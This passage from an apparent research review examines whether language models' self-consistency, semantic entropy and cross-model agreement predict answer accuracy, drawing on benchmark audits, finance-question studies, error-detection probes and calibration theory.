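Every model's correlation was higher on AIME than on GPQA, and the answer format probably explains much of the difference. A GPQA question has only three wrong options, while an AIME question has 999 possible wrong answers, so a model's wrong answers match more often on GPQA.

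Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measured how often two open-weight Qwen3 models repeat a wrong answer. Two wrong answers to the same GPQA question matched 61% to 77% of the time, depending on the model and whether it reasoned first. On AIME they matched 10% to 26% of the time. If wrong GPQA answers were spread evenly over the three wrong options, they would match only a third of the time, so the multiple-choice format isn't the only cause of the repetition.

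Multiple choice also produces lucky guesses, which no confidence score can tell from unlucky ones. Althoubi works out the resulting limit. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share K of the questions and guesses evenly on the rest. With a chance rate c, its accuracy is a = K + (1 − K)c. A perfect score ranks every known answer above every wrong one, but a lucky guess beats a wrong guess only half the time. The highest possible AUROC is therefore

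K/a + ½ × (1 − K)c/a.

Google's Gemma-3-12B got 38.6% of its GPQA answers right, which implies that it got about 18% right without luck and that more than half of its right answers were lucky. That puts the ceiling on its AUROC at 0.735, so the measured 0.605 is less bad than it looks. The same formula gives a ceiling of about 0.82 for GPT-4.1, which got 48% right. But its correlation of 0.20 corresponds to an AUROC of only about 0.6, so luck explains at most part of the shortfall.

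According to Zhang, Tang and colleagues, the AIME problems in the audit date from 1983 to 2025. Solutions to the older ones are easy to find online, so a model may have memorized some of them and would then repeat the right answers. That would raise the AIME correlations without making agreement a better predictor of accuracy on new problems.

### Does reasoning make agreement more reliable?

Prompting mini to reason step by step made its samples about 7 percentage points more accurate on both sets of questions. It did less to improve the confidence score, whose correlation with accuracy rose from 0.26 to 0.38 on GPQA, a borderline result, and hardly changed on AIME. Step-by-step answers were still the safest to accept on GPQA, where 28% of those with high agreement were wrong, compared with 39% for direct answers.

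Unlike Ding, Althoubi studied models trained to reason at length before answering. He used Qwen3 because users can switch its reasoning on or off without changing the model. He sampled eight answers per question on five benchmarks. Turning reasoning on made wrong answers match more often in all ten comparisons (two model sizes on each benchmark). On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the chance that two of the smaller model's wrong answers matched rose from 38% to 51%. The increase remained when he compared only questions on which the model made errors both with and without reasoning.

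Agreement ranked right and wrong answers slightly less well as a result:

| Model | MATH-500, reasoning off | MATH-500, reasoning on | Other four benchmarks, off | Other four benchmarks, on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.952 | 0.918 | 0.869 | 0.805 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.956 | 0.939 | 0.893 | 0.830 |

These AUROCs are high, and the loss is small and inconsistent across benchmarks. Reasoning also made the models much more accurate. On average, the share of questions on which fewer than half the samples were right fell from 37% to 14%. A user of the reasoning model therefore sees far fewer errors, but each error is more likely to be one that the model's samples agree on.

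### Other ways to measure confidence

Self-consistency takes a lot of compute because it needs many samples, so Ding compared it with two alternatives on 50 GPQA questions answered by mini. The first asked the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. The second showed the model its most common answer and measured the probability it assigned to the word "True". Self-consistency had the highest correlation with correctness, at 0.31, followed by stated confidence at 0.21 and the "True" probability at 0.19. With only 50 questions, these differences could easily be due to chance. Stated confidence was unusable on AIME, where mini gave a readable number on only three of 50 questions.

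How well the probability of a complete answer predicts correctness also depends on the task. Zenn and Geiping found that it did so best on MATH-500 and less well on GPQA. Ding found a difference in the same direction between maths and science questions. On a test of following instructions, more probable answers from models without post-training were more often wrong.

Althoubi tested seven ways of giving more confident samples more weight in a vote, on eight models and five benchmarks. None of the 280 combinations significantly beat a plain majority vote. The weighted vote chose the same answer as the majority vote 98.5% of the time. When the two differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time.

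### Shuffled options and a second company's models

A model may repeat the letter C because it favours the third option, whatever that option says. To test this, Ding shuffled the options of 48 GPQA questions in two ways and drew 50 samples for each order. Mini's majority answers went from 50% right in the original order to 29% in the shuffled ones, and GPT-4.1's from 46% to 39%. Neither drop is conclusive with so few questions. Stronger evidence is that mini chose the same content in every order on only 35% of the questions, and GPT-4.1 on 56%. Both models also picked D only about 15% of the time, whatever text it held. Some of the agreement in the main audit therefore came from the position of the options. An evaluator can remove this effect by shuffling the options before every sample and counting agreement on content, not letters.

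Ding also ran three of Anthropic's Claude models on 48 GPQA questions, with ten samples per question. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest self-consistency, 0.94, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right slightly more often, 63% of the time versus 58%. Among answers with at least 80% agreement, 36% of Opus's and 20% of Sonnet's were wrong. The correlations were 0.44 for Opus and 0.74 for Sonnet, both well above any in the main audit. The pattern resembles that of GPT-4.1 and mini, but the margins of error are wide, and the Claude models reasoned internally even when asked for a direct answer. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model were both wrong, they often chose the same wrong option.

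In the main audit, the students wrote their own prompts, may have shared code, and didn't record which model versions they used. Ding therefore repeated the comparison between mini and GPT-4.1 on 48 GPQA questions, using known versions of both models from April 2025. GPT-4.1 again had higher self-consistency, 0.89 against 0.82, and both models got 48% right. The correlations were 0.35 for GPT-4.1 and 0.41 for mini, a gap that could be due to chance. So GPT-4.1's excess agreement replicated clearly, but its weaker correlation is less certain.

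Some of the apparent errors may be mistakes in the answer key. On one question where the listed answer was B, GPT-4.1 and all three Claude models chose D. The main audit also covers only one family of models, which much stronger models have since surpassed, so its 48% is a reason for caution about high agreement, not an estimate for current models.

### When nearly every answer is unanimous

Agreement has little left to separate when a model hardly ever disagrees with itself and is hardly ever wrong. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, drew five samples per question from eight reasoning models on the LSAT, the admission test for US law schools. The results on 1,037 questions from ten past tests were:

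| Model | Majority answer right | All five samples agree |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 99.0% | 92.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.6% | 93.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 98.4% | 92.8% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 98.0% | 91.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.8% | 94.9% |
| QwQ-32B | 94.9% | 88.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B | 68.9% | 44.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B | 62.6% | 35.3% |

Unanimity clearly separates the two small models from the rest, but it doesn't help rank the top five by accuracy. DeepSeek-R1 was the most unanimous of the five and the least accurate. The models may have seen some of these questions in training, since the questions predate them. But the six larger models were also unanimous 92% to 97% of the time on a newer test of 77 questions that none of the models could have seen.

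Ku concludes that the strongest models' errors are usually the same in all five samples. This describes the errors left after a majority vote better than it describes errors in general. GPT-5's first answer was wrong on about 28 of the 1,037 questions, and the majority vote corrected 18 of them, so in those cases most of the other samples disagreed with the first. If the remaining ten or so errors were all unanimous, GPT-5's majority answers would be right 99% of the time when unanimous and 100% of the time when split. Higher self-consistency would then predict slightly lower accuracy, even though a unanimous answer would almost certainly be right. That answer would be trustworthy because GPT-5 is accurate on this kind of question, which the evaluator knows only from the answer key.

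### Agreement in meaning

Counting identical answers works for letters and numbers but not for sentences, because "Paris" and "It's the French capital" are the same answer. Semantic entropy gets around this by grouping samples that mean the same thing. A second language model judges whether each of two responses implies the other, and if so, they go in one group. With p as the share of samples in each group, the score is

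−Σ p log p.

Semantic entropy is 0 if all the samples mean the same thing. With five samples, it is 0.50 if four agree and one differs, and 1.61 if all five differ. High values should flag wrong answers.

Studies disagree on how well consistency predicts accuracy. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) reports AUROCs from 0.72 to 0.84 on five sets of questions, including trivia, biomedicine and arithmetic word problems. Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, tested ten models on eight question sets and got lower values for two of them, 0.53 to 0.77 for Llama-3-8B and 0.53 to 0.65 for GPT-4o-mini. On the biomedical questions used in both studies, the first reports 0.84, while the second reports 0.57 for Llama-3-8B and 0.60 for GPT-4o-mini. The studies used different models, and the second used GPT-4.1 nano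 to judge which answers were wrong. Mistakes by that judge would tend to lower the AUROC of any confidence score.

Perplexity measures how improbable the words of an answer were under the model that wrote it. It needs only one sample, so it takes less compute than semantic entropy, yet it did better on all eight sets of questions for GPT-4o-mini and on five for Llama-3-8B. Both methods were scored against the same labels, so noise in the judge's labels can't explain the difference.

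Semantic entropy does worst on questions that models tend to get wrong confidently. TruthfulQA is a benchmark built around popular misconceptions, which models pick up from human writing. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) measured an AUROC of 0.58 for semantic entropy on this benchmark. Wrong answers had higher entropy on average (0.115, against 0.060 for right ones), but both numbers are close to zero, so the model's answers to the same question seldom differed in meaning, whether they were right or wrong.

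*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) separated errors that a model repeated in all 15 samples from errors that varied. According to Althoubi, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88 on the varied errors and 0.46 on the repeated ones. The low score on repeated errors almost follows from the definition of semantic entropy, which is zero when all the samples mean the same thing. No right answer can score lower than zero, so the method can at best give a repeated error the same score as a right answer. A single AUROC for a whole benchmark therefore depends heavily on what proportion of the errors are repeated.

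### A model that judges its own answers

Many automated systems have a model check its own work, so it also matters whether a model's judgments agree with what it produced. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, asked models to produce something with a given property and then to judge whether it had that property. In one test, a model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes correct, then answers the new question. In others, it lists examples of a concept and later judges whether they are valid. The researchers ran twelve such tests on ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and adjusted the scores so that 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

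One study measured how often models repeated medical mistakes from an existing dataset of AI errors that doctors had confirmed. Across 440 combinations of model and medical concept, models that agreed with themselves more made more of these mistakes, even after an adjustment for their scores on a medical exam. The coefficient was 1.116 on a log-odds scale. By that estimate, a rise of 0.1 in agreement goes with about 12% higher odds of a mistake.

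This result comes from comparing models, so it depends on ten models, not 440 independent observations. When Mancoridis and Hitzig allowed for this, the association was still significant, but only just (p = 0.036). Within a single model, agreement on a concept did not predict mistakes on that concept (the coefficient fell to 0.147, with a standard error of 0.334).

One possible explanation is that some models tend to approve whatever they are shown. Such a model would score well on tests where approving its own work counts as agreement, and it might also miss dangerous omissions in medical advice. According to the paper, its tests can't fully separate this habit from a stable grasp of a concept. The association also weakened substantially when one of the twelve tests was left out. In that test, a model gives a right answer with an incomplete explanation and then judges it. Many of the doctors'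 complaints were about similar gaps. In cases about how urgently a patient needed care, for example, models often gave sound general advice but left out the warning signs that should send someone to hospital.

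## What share of a model's errors pass every check?

In the most detailed study so far, 60% of the wrong answers that two strong models gave to finance questions passed a consistency check. An agreement score can't detect these errors, however well it correlates with accuracy overall.

For anyone who relies on checks to catch mistakes, this share matters more than the correlation. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong, and an evaluator can use either of two checks:

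| | Check A | Check B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong answers that pass | 60 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Right answers that pass | 855 of 900 | 693 of 900 |
| Failed answers to review | 85 | 287 |
| Correlation between passing and being right | 0.38 | 0.38 |

The two checks have equal correlations, but if someone reviews and corrects every failed answer, 60 errors remain with check A and 20 with check B. Check B requires more than three times as much reviewing, which may well be worth it. The correlation alone doesn't show this tradeoff.

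### Four sets of finance questions

Zhang and colleagues drew 200 questions from each of four sets. Three were multiple choice: the Chartered Market Technician (CMT) exam and two levels of the Chartered Financial Analyst (CFA) exam. In the fourth, FinQA, the model must calculate a number from financial tables.

They changed each question in up to ten ways, with three variants of each kind. Some changes reordered, relabelled or reworded only the options. Others paraphrased the question, translated it, negated it, swapped symmetric conditions, or added true context or irrelevant text. The last kind repeated the question with different instructions for reasoning. GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered the questions. Each of the 23,170 observations compares one model's answer to a question with its answers to three variants of one kind, and counts as consistent if the agreement score is at least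 0.8 out of 1.

| | Right | Wrong | Error rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Consistent | 19,579 | 1,213 | 5.8% |
| Inconsistent | 1,577 | 801 | 33.7% |
| All | 21,156 | 2,014 | 8.7% |

An inconsistent answer is almost six times as likely to be wrong as a consistent one. A reviewer who checked only the inconsistent tenth of the answers would find 40% of the errors, almost four times as many as in a random tenth. The other 60% are in the consistent answers, so using only those answers would cut the error rate by just a third.

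Two-thirds of the inconsistent answers are right, because the error is often in one of the variants rather than in the answer someone would use. Discarding every inconsistent answer would therefore remove about two right answers for each wrong one.

The table also gives the numbers for the update rule described earlier. Wrong answers pass 60.2% of the time and right ones 92.5%, so a pass multiplies the odds of error by 0.65. Wrong answers fail 39.8% of the time and right ones 7.5%, so a failure multiplies the odds by 5.3. A failure therefore moves the odds much further than a pass does. They start at about 1 to 10.5 and either drop to 1 to 16 after a pass or rise to 1 to 2 after a failure.

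The share of errors that pass differs a lot between the question sets:

| Question set | Wrong answers | Of these, consistent | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CFA Level 1 | 515 | 248 | 48% |
| CFA Level 2 | 542 | 317 | 58% |
| CMT | 630 | 377 | 60% |
| FinQA | 327 | 271 | 83% |

The overall error rate is roughly 8% to 9% on every set, so an evaluator couldn't have predicted these shares from accuracy alone. FinQA's share is surprising, because the AIME maths problems also ask for a number and their wrong answers seldom matched. This is possibly because a model that takes a figure from the wrong row of a table, then calculates correctly, gets the same wrong number every time.

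### How firm is the 60%?

Raising the agreement threshold from 0.5 to 1 only reduces consistent errors from 7.2% to 5.05% of all observations, and 58% of all errors pass even the strictest threshold. Zhang and his co-authors take this stability as evidence that the errors are deeply fixed, but much of it results from how they calculate the score. For multiple-choice questions, the score is 1 − H/log n, where H is the entropy of the answers (a measure of how spread out they are) and n is the number of answers. With four answers, a 3–1 split scores 0.59 and a 2–2 split scores 0.5. No score between 0.59 and 1 is possible, so every threshold in that range requires all four answers to match.

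The same arithmetic affects another of the paper's main results, that 77.7% of the consistent errors (942 of 1,213) repeat an identical wrong answer in every variant. The three multiple-choice sets contributed exactly 942 consistent errors, and FinQA contributed the other 271. So it looks as if all the multiple-choice errors count as identical, as the threshold requires, and none of the FinQA errors do, perhaps because a model can write the same number in several ways. If so, the 77.7% reflects the mix of question formats and adds no evidence that the errors are stable.

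Four answers are also too few to show that an error is permanent. A model that gives a particular wrong answer 80% of the time will give it four times in a row in 41% of attempts. Some of the 1,213 errors would probably fail the same check if it used more variants. Others would fail a different kind of check, since each observation tests only one kind. The paper doesn't report the share of errors that pass all ten kinds, but it must be lower than 60% unless the same errors pass every time.

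The effective sample is also smaller than 23,170, because those observations come from only 800 questions, about 29 per question, and a model that gets a question wrong once is likely to get it wrong repeatedly. An error rate of 8.7% corresponds to about 70 questions. If the errors amounted to only 70 independent cases, the 95% range for the 60% figure would be roughly 49% to 71%.

Negation needs separate treatment because it changes the right answer. A model that gives the same answer to a question and its negation has probably missed the word "not", whereas it should give the same answer to a paraphrase. Consistent errors made up 6.26% of GPT 5.5's negation observations but only 0.24% of Claude's. If the scoring counted correctly changed answers as disagreement, that could explain Claude's low figure. It would also have put several hundred of Claude's right answers in the inconsistent group,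 making failed checks look less informative than they are. Only 42 of the 1,213 consistent errors involve negation, so excluding it could lower the main result from 60% to 59% at most.

All the evidence above comes from finance, but the law school admission tests described earlier allow a rough comparison. A majority vote corrected 18 of GPT-5's 28 or so errors, so at most 36% of them appeared in all five samples. The same calculation from Ku's data gives upper limits of 44% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70% for DeepSeek-R1. In Ding's audit, which used a looser standard of agreement, the share was about 70% for GPT-4.1 on hard science questions. We have no reason to expect the share to be the same for every model and subject.

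### Do consistent errors become rarer in larger models?

*Too Consistent to Detect* uses a much stricter definition. The researchers first took the answer a model gives when it always picks the most probable next word, then drew 15 more answers with some randomness. They counted a wrong first answer as a consistent error only if all 15 others meant the same thing. If a model gives a wrong answer 80% of the time, 15 further samples would all match it in fewer than 4% of cases, so this definition excludes most errors that are frequent but not near-certain.

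The evaluation covered five models from the Qwen2.5 family, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, and four from the Llama 3 family, with 1 to 70 billion. The questions came from SciQ (science) and TriviaQA (trivia). Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly.

If that pattern holds, checks catch a smaller share of errors as models improve. Suppose a small model makes 300 inconsistent errors and 100 consistent ones, and a larger model makes 100 of each. The larger model makes half as many errors, but 50% of them pass the checks, compared with 25% for the small model.

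The number could stay stable even if the larger models fail on different questions, because a model may learn the right answer to some questions and settle on a wrong answer to others. Mistakes in the answer key would also produce a stable number, because better models would keep giving right answers that are marked wrong. The researchers compared their automatic grading with human judgment on 300 answers and found one disagreement, but that comparison didn't test the answer key.

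The trend may also depend on how hard the questions are. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) drew at least 30 samples per question and split models' errors into bias, the part that stays the same across samples, and variance, the part that changes. In the Qwen3 family, bias made up a growing share of the error on easy questions as models got larger, which fits the result on SciQ and TriviaQA. On the hardest questions, its share stayed level or fell, though the trend was noisy. The errors that larger models still make may therefore be mostly consistent on easy questions but vary more between attempts on hard ones.

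Althoubi found that switching reasoning on makes a model's wrong answers match more often, while Hägele and his co-authors found that errors vary more when models reason for longer. These results seem to conflict, but Althoubi compared the same model with and without reasoning, whereas Hägele and his co-authors compared longer and shorter reasoning. Models tend to reason longer on harder questions, but difficulty can't fully explain the second result, because longer attempts at the same question also varied more than shorter ones. The findings can both be true if reasoning usually leads a model to one answer and an unusually long attempt is a sign that it hasn't settled on one.

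### Can other methods find them?

Repeating the question doesn't expose consistent errors, so *Too Consistent to Detect* tests four kinds of detector on them. Three use signals described earlier: the probability of the answer's words, the probability the model gives to "True" when judging its answer, and semantic entropy. The fourth is a probe, a small neural network trained on labeled examples to predict from the model's internal activations whether an answer is wrong.

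The researchers built two test sets for each model with the same number of right answers, one with only consistent errors and the other with only inconsistent errors. This table shows the AUROCs (0.5 is no better than chance) averaged over four models and both sets of questions.

| Detector | Consistent errors | Inconsistent errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Word probability | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Probability of "True" | 0.66 | 0.79 |
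| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Probe trained on the other question set | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| The same, with a second model | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| Probe trained on the same question set | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| The same, with a second model | 0.86 | 0.94 |

Every detector does worse on consistent errors, and semantic entropy's performance drops the most. The model's own judgment of its answer is a better detector of these errors, but still a weak one.

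The probes do much better, which suggests that a model's activations contain some information about its consistent errors that its repeated answers don't. However, the probes need marked answers for training, so they can't help an evaluator who has no right answers at all. They kept much of their accuracy when the researchers trained them on science questions and tested them on trivia, or the reverse. An evaluator might therefore be able to train a probe on a subject with known answers and use it on another, although science and trivia questions are fairly similar.

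In the rows with a second model, another language model reads the first one's answer, a second probe scores that model's activations, and the detector combines the two probes' scores. Part of the gain comes from using a better model. The probe on a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters scored 0.825 on consistent errors in science, while a probe on a Llama model ten times as large scored 0.874 alone. Adding a Llama model with only 3 billion parameters to the Qwen model also raised the combined score, to 0.845. A smaller model is unlikely to be more accurate, so some of the gain must come from its making different mistakes.

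### Popular misconceptions

If wrong answers are as consistent as right ones, consistency won't correlate with accuracy. Raj, Rosati and Majumdar (2022) reported an early example in *Measuring Reliability of Large Language Models through Semantic Consistency*. They wrote 3,962 paraphrases of the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, a benchmark of popular misconceptions, and measured whether models' answers kept the same meaning across the paraphrases. For OPT-2.7B, a small model from Meta, correlations between six measures of consistency and two of accuracy ranged from −0.25 to 0.11.

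*Semantic Consistency for Assuring Reliability of Large Language Models* (Raj, Gupta and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up with newer models, called consistency and accuracy independent properties, but its numbers are less clear. For a version of GPT-3, the consistency measure that best matched human judgment correlated with one measure of accuracy at 0.11 and with the other at 0.44. Both accuracy measures compare an answer's wording or meaning with reference answers, yet they correlated with each other at only 0.41. Measures this noisy would make any real link between consistency and accuracy look much weaker than it is.

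TruthfulQA is also an extreme case, because a misconception is just the kind of error that a model tends to repeat in every paraphrase.

Later work found both positive and negative correlations. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) compared models' accuracy with the share of their answers that stayed the same across paraphrases of a question, with each data point a model on one benchmark. The correlation was 0.79 for models with 16 to 150 billion parameters and −0.51 for smaller ones. Some of the small models were consistent but mostly wrong. Choosing among the small models by consistency alone would have tended to favor the less accurate ones.

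### Errors that several models share

A different model can expose a consistent error only if it doesn't make the same mistake. In the finance study, both models answered 4,264 of the same items. Both were wrong on 282 of these, including 159 on which both were consistently wrong. Zhang and his co-authors calculate that independent models would share about 45 errors, consistent or not. They report that the actual number was 3.54 times as high, but that ratio counts only the 159 consistent errors. Counting all 282 makes it 6.3 times as high.

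The paper's conclusion that combining models doesn't detect these errors is too strong. If both models made about the same number of errors on those items, each made roughly 440, and about a third of each model's errors were on items that the other got right. Comparing their answers would have exposed these errors, as well as any on items where both were wrong but gave different answers. Some overlap would also arise without any common misconception, because some questions are harder than others.

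*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. For 71 models on multiple-choice questions with four options, the average was 60%, compared with 33% for random choices among the wrong options. For 349 models on a second set of questions, most with ten options, it was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies, so better models may not check each other more reliably.

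However, random choice is too low a standard, because models can independently pick the same well-written wrong option. Tieman and Markou (2026) allowed for this in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, which compared 38 models on ten benchmarks. For each pair, they used the other 36 models to estimate how often two wrong answers to the same question coincide. The pairs shared more errors than this predicted, but the excess was modest. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, it was 0.17 for the pairs that wrote most alike and 0.09 for those that wrote least alike.

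They used a compression program to measure how similarly two models write. The program saves more space by compressing two texts together when the texts share patterns. This method needs only the models' answers to open-ended prompts, so an evaluator could use it to choose a second model without knowing any correct answers. However, it had only a weak rank correlation with shared errors (−0.22) after adjusting for the models' accuracy and how similar their answers were in meaning.

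*Too Consistent to Detect* reports far less overlap. Llama 3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a consistent error. This doesn't contradict the 60%, because Kim and his co-authors looked only at questions that both models got wrong, while the 9.6% also includes questions that Llama got right. The questions in *Too Consistent to Detect* also had no answer options, so two wrong answers were less likely to match.

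With current models, checking against a different model also exposes more errors than asking the same model again. *From Seeing to Reporting* (2026) tested GPT-6.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 on a visual task that required clicking the right point. The models repeated 64% to 83% of their own errors on a second attempt, while a different model made the same errors 29% to 48% of the time. When two clicks had to be fairly close together to count as agreeing, a second attempt by GPT-6.1 exposed 4 of its 23 errors, while another model exposed 14.

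Adding many more models doesn't remove the remaining errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The weaker models probably also lowered the vote's accuracy. A smaller panel did better in *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), where four models from different families were unanimously wrong on only 6 of 198 graduate-level science questions and on none of 530 maths problems.

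The paper counts four of those six as genuine errors. In one, all four models gave the energy needed to form a compound as 1,900 kilojoules per mole, while the answer key gave 11.44 kilojoules per gram. These are the same quantity in different units, so the models had followed a shared convention for reporting it. Whether their answer is an error depends on which units the question required, which can't be determined from the models' agreement.

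Forecasts need a different measure, because two models rarely state the same wrong probability. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people, and concludes that asking all three models is hardly better than asking one. But an error here is the gap between a forecast and the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every forecaster. Two forecasters who both give an event its true probability of 70% will always miss by the same amount, so their errors correlate perfectly even though neither has made a mistake.

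## Why do consistency and accuracy go together, and why does the link vary?

Consistency and accuracy go together partly because a model that is seldom wrong can seldom give conflicting answers. If a model's answer frequencies are calibrated, two of its answers to the same question differ exactly as often as an answer is wrong. Reported correlations range from about 0.2 to above 0.9 because many models are overconfident, the models or questions compared vary much more in some studies than in others, and several correlations rest on about a dozen data points.

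Accurate models are always consistent, but inaccurate models can be consistent too. The error rate is at least half the share of contradictory pairs, so a model that gets 2% of its answers wrong can contradict itself on at most 4% of pairs, while one that gets 40% wrong can contradict itself on anywhere from 0% to 80%. The correlation between consistency and accuracy across a group of models therefore depends largely on how consistent the inaccurate ones are.

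### When disagreement equals error

Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, trained pairs of image classification networks with the same design and counted how often the two gave different labels to new images. If each network mislabels a share ε of the images, the disagreement rate could be anywhere from 0 to 2ε, but it was close to ε. In one experiment on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten categories, networks that differed only in their random starting weights had an average error of 33.7% and disagreed on 30.7% of images. When the training images differed too, the average error was 33.6% and the disagreement rate was 34.8%.

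Jiang and his co-authors traced this to calibration, and their proof also covers a single model that draws its answers at random. Suppose a language model answers "yes" to each of a group of questions in 70% of samples and "no" in 30%. Two samples for the same question agree with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. If the model is calibrated, "yes" is the right answer to 70% of these questions, so a single sample is right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, which is also 0.58. In general, if the model gives answer k with frequency pₖ, and answers with that frequency are right a share pₖ of the time, then on average over the questions

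P(two samples agree) = Σ pₖ² = P(one sample is right).

If a model is calibrated, the correct answer behaves like another sample from the model, so two samples disagree as often as a sample disagrees with the answer key. An evaluator could therefore calculate accuracy without an answer key. In the earlier example, a model answered 120 of 1,000 pairs of questions inconsistently, which left its error rate anywhere between 6% and 94%. If the model were calibrated and the two wordings worked like two samples, its error rate would be 12%.

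The equality holds for groups of questions, but agreement and accuracy can differ widely on a single question. If the right answer to one of the questions above is "no", two samples still agree 58% of the time, but a single sample is right only 30% of the time.

Kirsch and Gal (2022) give a shorter proof in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* and object that the method is circular. An evaluator needs the right answers to check whether a model is calibrated on new questions, and anyone who has those answers can measure accuracy directly. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge the problem. The error from wrongly assuming calibration can be large. In an example from Kirsch and Gal, one of two categories is right 70% of the time, but the model picks it only 20% of the time. Two samples agree with probability 0.2² + 0.8² = 0.68, while the accuracy is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8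 = 0.38.

In tests of 25 networks trained on CIFAR-10, calibration got worse as the tests included images on which the networks disagreed more, and worse still when some images came from a different source. Calibration is least reliable when disagreement is high, which is when an evaluator most needs it. Even so, error kept rising almost in step with disagreement, and the gap between the two levelled off. Disagreement tracked error better than one would expect from the calibration measurements, and nobody has fully explained why.

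### Which language models are calibrated?

How well a language model's consistency predicts its accuracy depends on how developers trained it. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 650 experiments on trivia, other factual questions and maths, with 50 samples per question. The researchers grouped answers with the same meaning and compared how often the most common answer appeared with how often it was right. Nearly all base models, which have only learned to predict text, were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Many models trained further as assistants were overconfident.

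One explanation is that training on text prediction penalizes miscalibration. If a model gives its most common answer 70% of the time but that answer is right only 60% of the time, it would predict text better by lowering the answer's probability. Training should remove such easy errors, provided the model can predict how its answers will be distributed. Training that rewards preferred answers has no such penalty. Among three versions of one Mistral model, the base version and one fine-tuned on example answers were better calibrated than the third, which developers had also trained to favour the better of two answers.

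Step-by-step reasoning also worsened calibration on maths problems, sometimes in the opposite direction. When a base model reasoned before answering grade-school problems, its most common answer was almost always right, even if only a modest share of samples gave it, so low agreement understated the model's accuracy.

Nakkiran and colleagues also offer a partial way around the circularity. They trained small add-ons to predict the distribution of a base model's own answers from the question alone. Models whose answers were easy to predict tended to be well calibrated, and the test doesn't require knowing the correct answers. But the theory covers only models trained to predict text, and most models people use have had further training.

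When a model is overconfident, its agreement rate exceeds its accuracy, but the two can still be correlated. If answers with 90% agreement were right 60% of the time and answers with 50% agreement were right 20% of the time, self-consistency would overstate accuracy but still rank the answers well. The correlation weakens when right and wrong answers both reach high agreement, as happened with GPT-4.1 on the science questions in Ding's audit.

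### Better models are better at both

Calibration also explains why consistency and accuracy correlate across models. If the models are calibrated, the more accurate ones must also be more consistent. Nakkiran and colleagues found no correlation between calibration error and accuracy among base models that answered directly, so this relationship should hold for both weak and strong models of that kind.

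But a correlation that comes from differences in general ability may be of little use for comparing two models of equal ability. The two equally strong versions of Stockfish had very different violation rates. In Ding's repeat experiment, GPT-4.1 was more self-consistent than its mini version, although both got 48% of the questions right.

An evaluator who already has exam scores for two models needs to know what a consistency score would add. On the market questions in the study by Paleka and colleagues, violations correlated with Brier scores at 0.62 and exam errors correlated with Brier scores at 0.55. Statisticians can estimate the correlation that would remain among models with the same exam score. With c for consistency violations, b for Brier score and e for exam errors, this partial correlation is

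(r_cb − r_eb × r_ce) / √((1 − r_eb²)(1 − r_ce²)).

The paper doesn't give r_ce, the correlation between violations and exam errors. The partial correlation would be 0.48 if r_ce were 0.5, 0.39 if it were 0.7, and 0.34 if it were 0.9. With 14 forecasters, a partial correlation has to exceed about 0.55 to differ significantly from zero. So consistency may well help predict accuracy beyond what an exam score predicts, but this study is too small to show it.

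The image classifiers are a more encouraging example, because most of the link remained among more similar networks. In a typical experiment by Jiang and colleagues, the squared correlation between disagreement and error was above 0.85 across all the networks. Some of the networks were trained on altered copies of the images, which usually improves accuracy. Within that group, and within the group trained without altered copies, the squared correlation was around 0.7. The ordinary correlation therefore fell from about 0.92 to 0.84.

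### Harder questions lower both

Question difficulty can create a correlation within a single model, because hard questions tend to produce both more errors and more disagreement. In the invented example below, a model attempts 200 tasks several times each:

| Tasks | Done consistently | Right | Done inconsistently | Right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 90 | 81 (90%) | 10 | 9 (90%) |
| Hard | 20 | 6 (30%) | 80 | 24 (30%) |
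| All | 110 | 87 (79%) | 90 | 33 (37%) |

Overall, consistent tasks are right more than twice as often as inconsistent ones. Among tasks of equal difficulty, consistency makes no difference at all.

*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* tested agents built on four models with 200 questions that required combining facts from different Wikipedia paragraphs. The agents could search for documents, open them and submit an answer. Each model attempted every question ten times, for 8,000 runs in total. The study counted a task as consistent if the ten runs followed at most two different sequences of actions, and as inconsistent if they followed four or more.

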